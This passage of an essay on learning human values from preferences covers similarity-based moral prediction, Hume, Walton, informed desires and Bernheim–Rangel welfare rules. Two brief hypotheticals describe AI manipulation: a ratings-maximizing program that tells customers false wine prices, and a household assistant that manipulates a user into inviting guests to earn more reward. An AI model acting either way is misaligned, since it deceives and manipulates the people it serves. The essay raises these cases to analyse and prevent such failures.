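A program then learned from ratings of 25 of the actions and had to choose among the other 25, which it had never seen. It had no description of the actions, only a table of how similar each pair was. In simplified form, it predicted the rating of a new action by averaging the ratings of known actions, with more weight on the similar ones. Suppose the known actions are stealing a quarter, rated 10, and paying for a coffee, rated 80, and the new action is stealing a sweet. If the table gives theft a weight of 0.9 and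 coffee 0.1, the prediction is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. If the measure of similarity changes so that the weights are reversed, the prediction is 73, even though the known ratings are the same.

One test compared people's similarity judgments with a table based only on the number of characters in each description. The results below are for the new actions. A "bad" choice is one that people had rated below 50.

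| Quality to be learned | Average rating of chosen actions, human similarity | Average rating, similarity by length | Bad choices per 1,000, human similarity | Bad choices per 1,000, similarity by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 71 | 52 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 85 | 51 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 72 | 48 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 58 | 40 | 410 | 562 |

Human similarity helped a great deal with morality and fairness. It helped less with compassion, where 41% of the choices were still bad. Length is an easy baseline to beat, so Wynn and colleagues also took similarity tables from 20 language models. Programs using tables closer to the human one tended to choose new actions with higher moral ratings (rank correlation 0.63). Other differences between the models could explain part of this correlation. But the programs also improved when the researchers gradually changed the models'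 tables to resemble the human one, which is better evidence that this resemblance itself made the difference.

The correlation was stronger, at 0.77, when the researchers compared only the similarities between known actions and new ones, as they had predicted mathematically. To judge a new case, a program mainly needs information about which old cases it resembles.

These results fit McDowell's view that a learner needs to group things as people do. They also fit the view of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, since people may group acts together because of a descriptive pattern they have noticed. The experiment can't separate the two views, because people may have used moral judgment when they rated similarity, even though nobody asked them to. For example, stealing from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay a taxi driver may seem alike partly because both are wrong. If so, the program's inputs already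 contained some of the moral judgment it was supposed to learn.

The experiment wasn't designed to test reversals either. Stopping bringing wine to a friend's house might seem mean if he weren't an alcoholic, but the 50 actions didn't include that version. With only 25 actions to learn from, the results can also depend on which 25 are used. The table based on length did slightly worse than the human one even at predicting the length of new descriptions, apparently because of a few unlucky splits.

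### Does evidence about taste carry over to morals?

Most of the evidence about context concerns beer, wine, pictures, smells and music. If one person enjoys dissonant chords and another doesn't, neither has to think the other is wrong, but people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong usually think somebody is mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains that Kant set two basic conditions for a judgment of taste. It must rest on the person's own pleasure or displeasure (subjectivity), and she must expect others to agree (universality). Someone who says "I like this beer" is reporting only her own pleasure, but someone who calls a painting beautiful may also expect others to agree.

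This difference affects the right target for a predictor. Once a model perfectly predicts how much each drinker likes each beer, there is nothing more to learn about their tastes in beer, but a model that perfectly predicts everyone's moral verdicts would also reproduce their mistakes. If two people disagree about the same act and the question has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, yet the model would predict both verdicts.

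Averaging the verdicts doesn't solve this. If half the raters give an act 0 for morality and half give it 100, the average of 50 matches nobody's opinion, and the act may deserve either score. Wynn and colleagues used moral ratings that were averages of 20 people's answers. A brewer can use such an average to forecast sales even when tastes are divided, but for a moral question it is at most evidence about the answer.

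The argument that we must have learned a pattern has the same limit. Väyrynen points out that someone can fully understand an evaluative word and still be mistaken about what it applies to. So how people extend "wrong" to new cases is evidence of a pattern in what they call wrong, which may differ from what is wrong.

Some of the earlier findings still apply to moral judgments because they are mathematical. A hidden variable biases a model's weights in the same way whether people are rating beers or lies, and comparisons with hidden context still produce a ranking by number of wins. The measured sizes of the effects may differ, however, so to find out how much of people's moral views is private, someone would have to ask the same people about the same moral cases twice.

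Moral context may also be easier to record, because people expect one another to explain their moral verdicts but don't expect a wine drinker to explain why she preferred the second glass. Jackson, Pettit and Smith note that people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and those who call contraception unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. In each case the critic asks for a difference that could justify the different verdicts, much as Broome does for options.

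Those explanations could help determine which facts a model should include, but people can be as wrong about their reasons as the cola drinkers were about their drinks. Someone who judges a stranger more harshly because of his accent may sincerely say she did so because he was rude. A model trained on her stated reasons would have no feature for the accent.

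## Which context effects should count as part of what people value?

Suppose a programmer gives the model a feature for the stranger's accent, and the model then predicts a person's harsh verdicts perfectly. Its predictions are now as unfair as her verdicts. She might be horrified to learn that the accent had swayed her, and if so, the model has reproduced a mistake rather than something she values.

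In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) describes a simpler mistake. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray she doesn't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the fuller tray even though they understand the rule. A model could predict these choices perfectly, but anyone who inferred the children's wishes directly from them would conclude that the children want fewer treats.

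Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from their errors, so someone has to decide which influences to treat as errors. The decision has practical consequences. In the Bonn experiment, people enjoyed the same wines more when told they cost €18 rather than €3. A program that had learned this and tried to maximize ratings would tell every customer that the wine cost €18.

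*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for relying less on observed behaviour and more on rules about how people ought to choose. One such rule is to collect preferences by a method that makes circular ones impossible. That would remove one kind of error, but not a consistent bias such as judging everyone with a certain accent harshly.

### Hume's unprejudiced critics

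The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), considers the view that every feeling is right because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view, a thousand people can all feel differently about one poem without anyone being mistaken. Hume thought nobody believes this in practice, because anyone who ranked the minor poet Ogilby with Milton would seem ridiculous.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense and delicate perception, have practised judging and comparing many works, and are free of prejudice. He says a critic must "allow nothing to enter into his consideration, but the very object" he is judging.

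Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom. No similar discovery could support a drinker who prefers a glass labelled €18 to a cheaper one when both contain the same wine.

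Hume does allow for some context, however. A critic who reads a speech written for a foreign audience must put himself in that audience's position and consider their opinions and even their prejudices. Hume also blames nobody for disagreements that come from temperament or from the customs of their time or country. He says that a man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody can show that one of these preferences is better. His tolerance of old customs doesn't extend to morals, though. He accepts ancient poems in which princesses carry water from the spring, but not those that describe cruelty without disapproval.

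A developer could follow Hume by collecting ratings only from practised judges in suitable conditions, as the beer researchers did with their trained panel. But people may mistake their own culture's training for good taste. Hume wrote that a crude painting would impress "a peasant or Indian". By the same reasoning, musicians from Boston would count as better judges of harmony than Tsimane' listeners because they have heard more of it. Yet the Tsimane', who hear consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant, don't seem to be missing anything.

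### What would she want if she knew more?

Other philosophers appeal to what the person herself would want if she were better informed, rather than to expert critics. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reminders of the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

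Both accounts exclude the effect of a false price. Someone who learns that her €18 wine really costs €12 no longer has the belief that increased her pleasure. But if a wine really costs €90, full information includes the price, and she may go on enjoying it more for that reason, perhaps even after reading about the wine experiments. Informed preferences therefore exclude context effects that depend on false beliefs, but not those that depend on true ones.

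Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider informed preferences a partial solution. Informed preferences work when people change their minds because they have learned something. They don't help when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, or stops wanting things that an oppressive society has denied her, because the change didn't leave her better informed. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that someone has to decide what counts as full information, which can't be determined from a list of preferences.

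### Why some context belongs in the judgment

Sotala cites an experiment in which rats that disliked very salty water came to like it after researchers deprived them of salt. It would be odd to call this change a bias, since the rats now needed salt. A model of what is good for a rat should include the state of its body.

The philosopher Kendall Walton made a similar case for art in *Categories of Art* (1970). He imagined a society that has no paintings but makes sculpted reliefs called "guernicas", which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but have surfaces that rise and fall in different ways. Picasso's painting would be an unusually flat guernica. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton guessed that these people would find it cold, lifeless, serene or dull, rather than violent and dynamic as we do.

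The difference comes from what each group takes for granted. We expect paintings to be flat, so we ignore the flatness of *Guernica* and notice its shapes. The other society expects the shapes and notices the flatness. Walton concluded that a work has the aesthetic properties it appears to have when someone perceives it in the correct category. Carlson, another philosopher, summarises the theory as making the truth of an aesthetic judgment depend on two things, which we can write as

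aesthetic quality = g(perceptible features, correct category)

The correct category depends partly on history, such as what the artist intended and which categories her society recognised. Two objects whose images are identical pixel for pixel can therefore differ in aesthetic quality. Walton later restates the argument in *Aesthetic Properties*, where he imagines finding a plain guernica on loan from a Martian museum. Someone who took it for a painting would misjudge it, and so would any model given only the image.

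Walton thinks viewers don't need to know the history, because seeing many works of one kind trains them to perceive new ones in that category without thinking about it. A network trained on enough pictures might learn to do something similar, and would go wrong only in unusual cases like the Martian one.

The theory also suggests a way to distinguish between kinds of information about a drink. Sourness is a fault in a lager but normal in a sour beer, so a taster who knows the style can judge the beer more accurately. Knowing the price doesn't help in the same way, because "expensive" isn't a style of beer with its own standard for how it should taste.

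### Forgeries and perfect copies

In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold several of his own paintings as works by Vermeer. Experts admired them until he confessed to painting them, even though the paintings themselves had not changed.

According to Walton, people rarely see a picture as "a thing forged" the way they see one as a cubist painting. But learning that a picture is a forgery can change which category is correct for it, and so which aesthetic properties it has. For example, a way of painting light that would have been inventive in 1660 was an imitation in 1937.

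People may also care about an original for reasons unrelated to how it looks. Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and Authenticity*, asked people about imaginary cases of exact duplication. Their results suggest that people value an original painting more than a perfect copy partly because it came from a unique creative act and the artist touched it. A predictor that has only images must assign the same value to both.

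This preference resembles others that few people would want to correct, though one could call it a superstition. A widow who knows that a new ring is identical to her wedding ring may still refuse to exchange them, because she cares about her ring's history and the new ring has a different one.

### Choices that never contradict each other

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted a way to judge what is better for people without first settling such questions. (Rangel also worked on the experiment with the $90 wine.) In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is a frame, meaning a circumstance that may influence the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are for the person. Their main rule is

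x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the frame

Suppose a host offers a guest a free drink: wine A, wine B or cider. In frame 1 the host says that A is the expensive wine, and in frame 2 that B is.

| Options | Choice in frame 1 | Choice in frame 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | Neither is better |
| A or cider | A | A | A is better |
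| B or cider | B | B | B is better |
| A, B or cider | A | B | Consistent with the above |

The host should therefore serve wine instead of cider, but has no reason to choose one wine over the other. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same choices would rank the wines anyway. If 60% of the choices came from frame 1, the model would rank A first only because the host had praised A more often.

Because the rule is so cautious, it may settle very little. Each additional frame can remove verdicts but never add any. If the guest once picks cider because somebody told her that wine A is vinegar, the rule no longer ranks A above cider. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. People also make random slips, so with enough data the rule would have to require "hardly ever" instead of "never".

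The rule also depends on what counts as a frame. The guest's choices between the wines conflict if the price is a frame. They don't conflict if the price is part of the option, because "A, said to be expensive" and "A, said to be cheap" are then different drinks. The same question arose with Sen's last apple. Edelman and colleagues object to the whole approach on this ground, arguing that deciding which conditions are irrelevant to a person's welfare already requires a view about what is good for her.

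### Is there anything underneath the context?

Many economists hope to go further than Bernheim and Rangel by removing the effects of framing and recovering the preferences a person would have without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that her psychology distorts. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent.

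"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an imaginary person with ordinary human feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. In a cafeteria, he may feel more like having whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. His desire depends on what he sees first, not on a mistake in logic or a forgotten fact. He has no errors to correct, so correcting errors wouldn't reveal whether he "really" prefers cake or fruit.

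The argument is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel, because under their rule neither option would count as better. It is a serious problem for a program that tries to remove the effects of context from someone's choices and act on the preferences that remain, because there may be none. *Constructive Alignment* raises the related problem that people have preferences at several levels, from passing wishes to lifelong commitments, and it is unclear which level should take priority.

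People can have values even if they lack context-free preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct preferences as they go along, but think people construct them from reasons and values. The man in the cafeteria may have no settled view about cake, yet care a great deal about his health or eating with friends.

### Feelings as evidence about values

People sometimes say they thought they wanted something but found it disappointing, or that an ambition turned out to be their parents' and not their own. They talk as though they had beliefs about their values and those beliefs could be wrong. One proposal takes this literally and treats a pleasant or unpleasant feeling as evidence about what someone values. Like other evidence, a feeling counts for less when something other than their values explains it.

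Suppose a drinker thinks it equally likely that a new wine suits her taste and that it doesn't. Without a price, she has an 80% chance of enjoying it if it suits her and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If she enjoys it, the probability that it suits her rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose that a high price raises those chances to 90% and 60%, because it makes even an unsuitable wine pleasant. If she enjoys the wine after seeing the price, the probability is only

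0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

When someone enjoys a wine she knows is expensive, her pleasure is still evidence that the wine suits her, but it is weaker evidence because the price may have caused it. Statisticians call this explaining away. It allows a feeling to count partially, rather than fully or not at all. People already reason this way. For example, someone who recoils from a plate of snails may discount her disgust because she knows she is squeamish about anything slimy.

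The calculation needs a definition of "suits her taste" that is separate from what she enjoys. For wine, it could mean that she would enjoy it in a blind tasting. No such test exists for a career or a friendship, and her changing opinions may not be getting closer to any fixed set of values. Experiments can measure how much a price raises the chance of pleasure, but they can't show that a blind tasting is the right test of her taste.

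### Three cases

The tests agree on some cases and disagree on others. Suppose a drinker enjoys a wine more because she wrongly thinks it is expensive, a visitor learns that her favourite Vermeer is a forgery, and a cook who would eat stew if she were alone prepares an elaborate fish to honour her guests.

| Test | Wine wrongly thought expensive | Painting found to be forged | Dish chosen to honour guests |
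|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's critics | Ignore the price | Unclear | Count the guests if honouring them is the dish's purpose |
| Informed preferences | Ignore the false price | Count who painted it, if she still cares once informed | Count the guests if she would still want to honour them |
| Walton's categories | Ignore the price | Count the forgery if it changes the correct category | Count the occasion if a festive dish has its own standards |
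| Bernheim and Rangel | No verdict if the price is a frame | Depends on whether authorship is a frame | Depends on whether the guests are a frame |
| Feelings as evidence | Give her pleasure less weight | Give her earlier awe less weight | Give less weight to any fear of embarrassment |

Hume's test is unclear for the forgery because two of his requirements conflict. Hume says a critic should consider only the object, which hasn't changed, but should also judge a work by its purpose and from the position of its intended audience. A forgery's purpose is to deceive that audience.

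The false price is not a reason to think the wine better under any of the tests, but the guests count for something under most of them. This is probably because the guests change what the cook is doing. She is feeding people she wants to please, while the drinker has the same wine and a false belief. The forgery is harder to judge. The visitor also had a false belief, but it was about the painting's history, which she may value for its own sake.

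Whether to count an effect can also depend on the decision. The drinker did enjoy the wine more, but she should ignore that extra pleasure if she is choosing what to buy for a blind tasting. If a friend actually spent €90 on a bottle for her birthday, however, he might reasonably mention the price.

### Norms that depend on the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI developers need to find out what each person's preferences would be without context. They propose that a system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. Developers of a wine recommendation program could then adopt a rule against lying about prices without settling whether pleasure caused by a price is genuine.

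They argue that current training already works somewhat like this. People who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which one follows the instructions better or does less harm, not which they would enjoy more, so their choices are evidence about what makes a good assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this interpretation and adds that the finished model keeps optimizing for a snapshot of those judgments while its users and the world change.

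Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also show that recording the context can create a new problem. Suppose that a program's reward depends on the context, and that it tries to maximize the total:

total = R(action 1, context 1) + R(action 2, context 2) + …

In the earlier example of two beers, the best choice was worth 5 to the drinker when she was alone and 20 when she had guests. A household assistant that maximized this value would gain 15 points every time it manipulated her into inviting people over, even if she wanted a quiet evening. A perfect model of her preferences in both contexts would not prevent this.

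As a remedy, they suggest giving the assistant preferences between actions within each context but none between contexts. It would serve plain beer on quiet evenings and prestigious beer at parties, with no preference about which kind of evening she has. In 2024 they said it was still unclear how to build this into large systems.

Role norms can still reflect prejudice. A community that looks down on certain accents could agree on a standard for polite speech that disfavours them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly address this by favouring standards that each person affected could accept, rather than those that satisfy the most preferences. But the result then depends on who takes part and how freely they can object.

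### Asking what people pay attention to

Another approach asks people directly which parts of a context matter to them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value by this definition, because it reflects something they cherish.

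Their method has three steps:

1. A chatbot asks a participant how an AI should respond in a particular situation, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. It then asks what she would pay attention to in making such a choice.
2. It turns the answers into a short "values card". Someone who begins with a slogan may end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.
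3. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their answers form a "moral graph", in which each link records the context, the two values and which one people thought wiser.

Because each comparison is made in a particular context, a value can take priority in one situation but not in another. The definition also helps sort the three cases by whether people care about something for its own sake. Price is usually only a means of finding good wine, but a cook may care about making guests feel welcome as an end in itself, and a viewer may care in the same way about whether Vermeer really painted a picture.

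Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if their own value hadn't won. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them as experts.

These are good results for such divisive subjects, but they show that people liked the process, not that it found their values. The researchers didn't train a model on the graph. Because the chatbot wrote the cards, participants may have accepted an attractive description they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about other methods that use written statements of values, and it applies to interviews too. They say their broader programme, "thick models of value", is still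 mostly theoretical.

Some kind of questioning seems necessary, however. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one comparison between two answers can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that people often can't express their values except in concrete situations. Someone may generally rank freedom above safety but reverse the order in a pandemic. They propose using software to detect when the values inferred for one person differ from those inferred for society as a whole, and to check whether it has misread her by asking about specific choices, such as why she voted for a certain proposal. Smart and colleagues warn that developers are moving in the opposite direction by replacing human judgments with those of language models, which gives people fewer chances to contest the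 values that AI systems learn.

### The case for staying with preferences

Defenders of preference learning can reply that their critics define preferences too narrowly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), argues that AI should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. His definition covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, which would include being honest, honouring guests and owning a real Vermeer. An uncertain machine also has a reason to ask before acting on what it has inferred.

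On this view, interviews and values cards are simply better data about preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. That is true, but a program could also learn from what she says about her choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning suits limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They also accept that a utility function can represent the importance of keeping a promise, because it can cover whole histories. But they worry that a function this flexible fits any behaviour, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A program therefore needs assumptions about which reasons people act on, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to state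 those assumptions openly.

Reasons matter most in situations that nobody has faced before. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that landowners also owned the air above their land without limit. After the invention of aeroplanes, this would have let them sue every airline that flew overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. To tell whether landowners would mind the change, someone had to ask what they wanted the air for, because a record of their old preference for unlimited ownership wouldn't have been enough.
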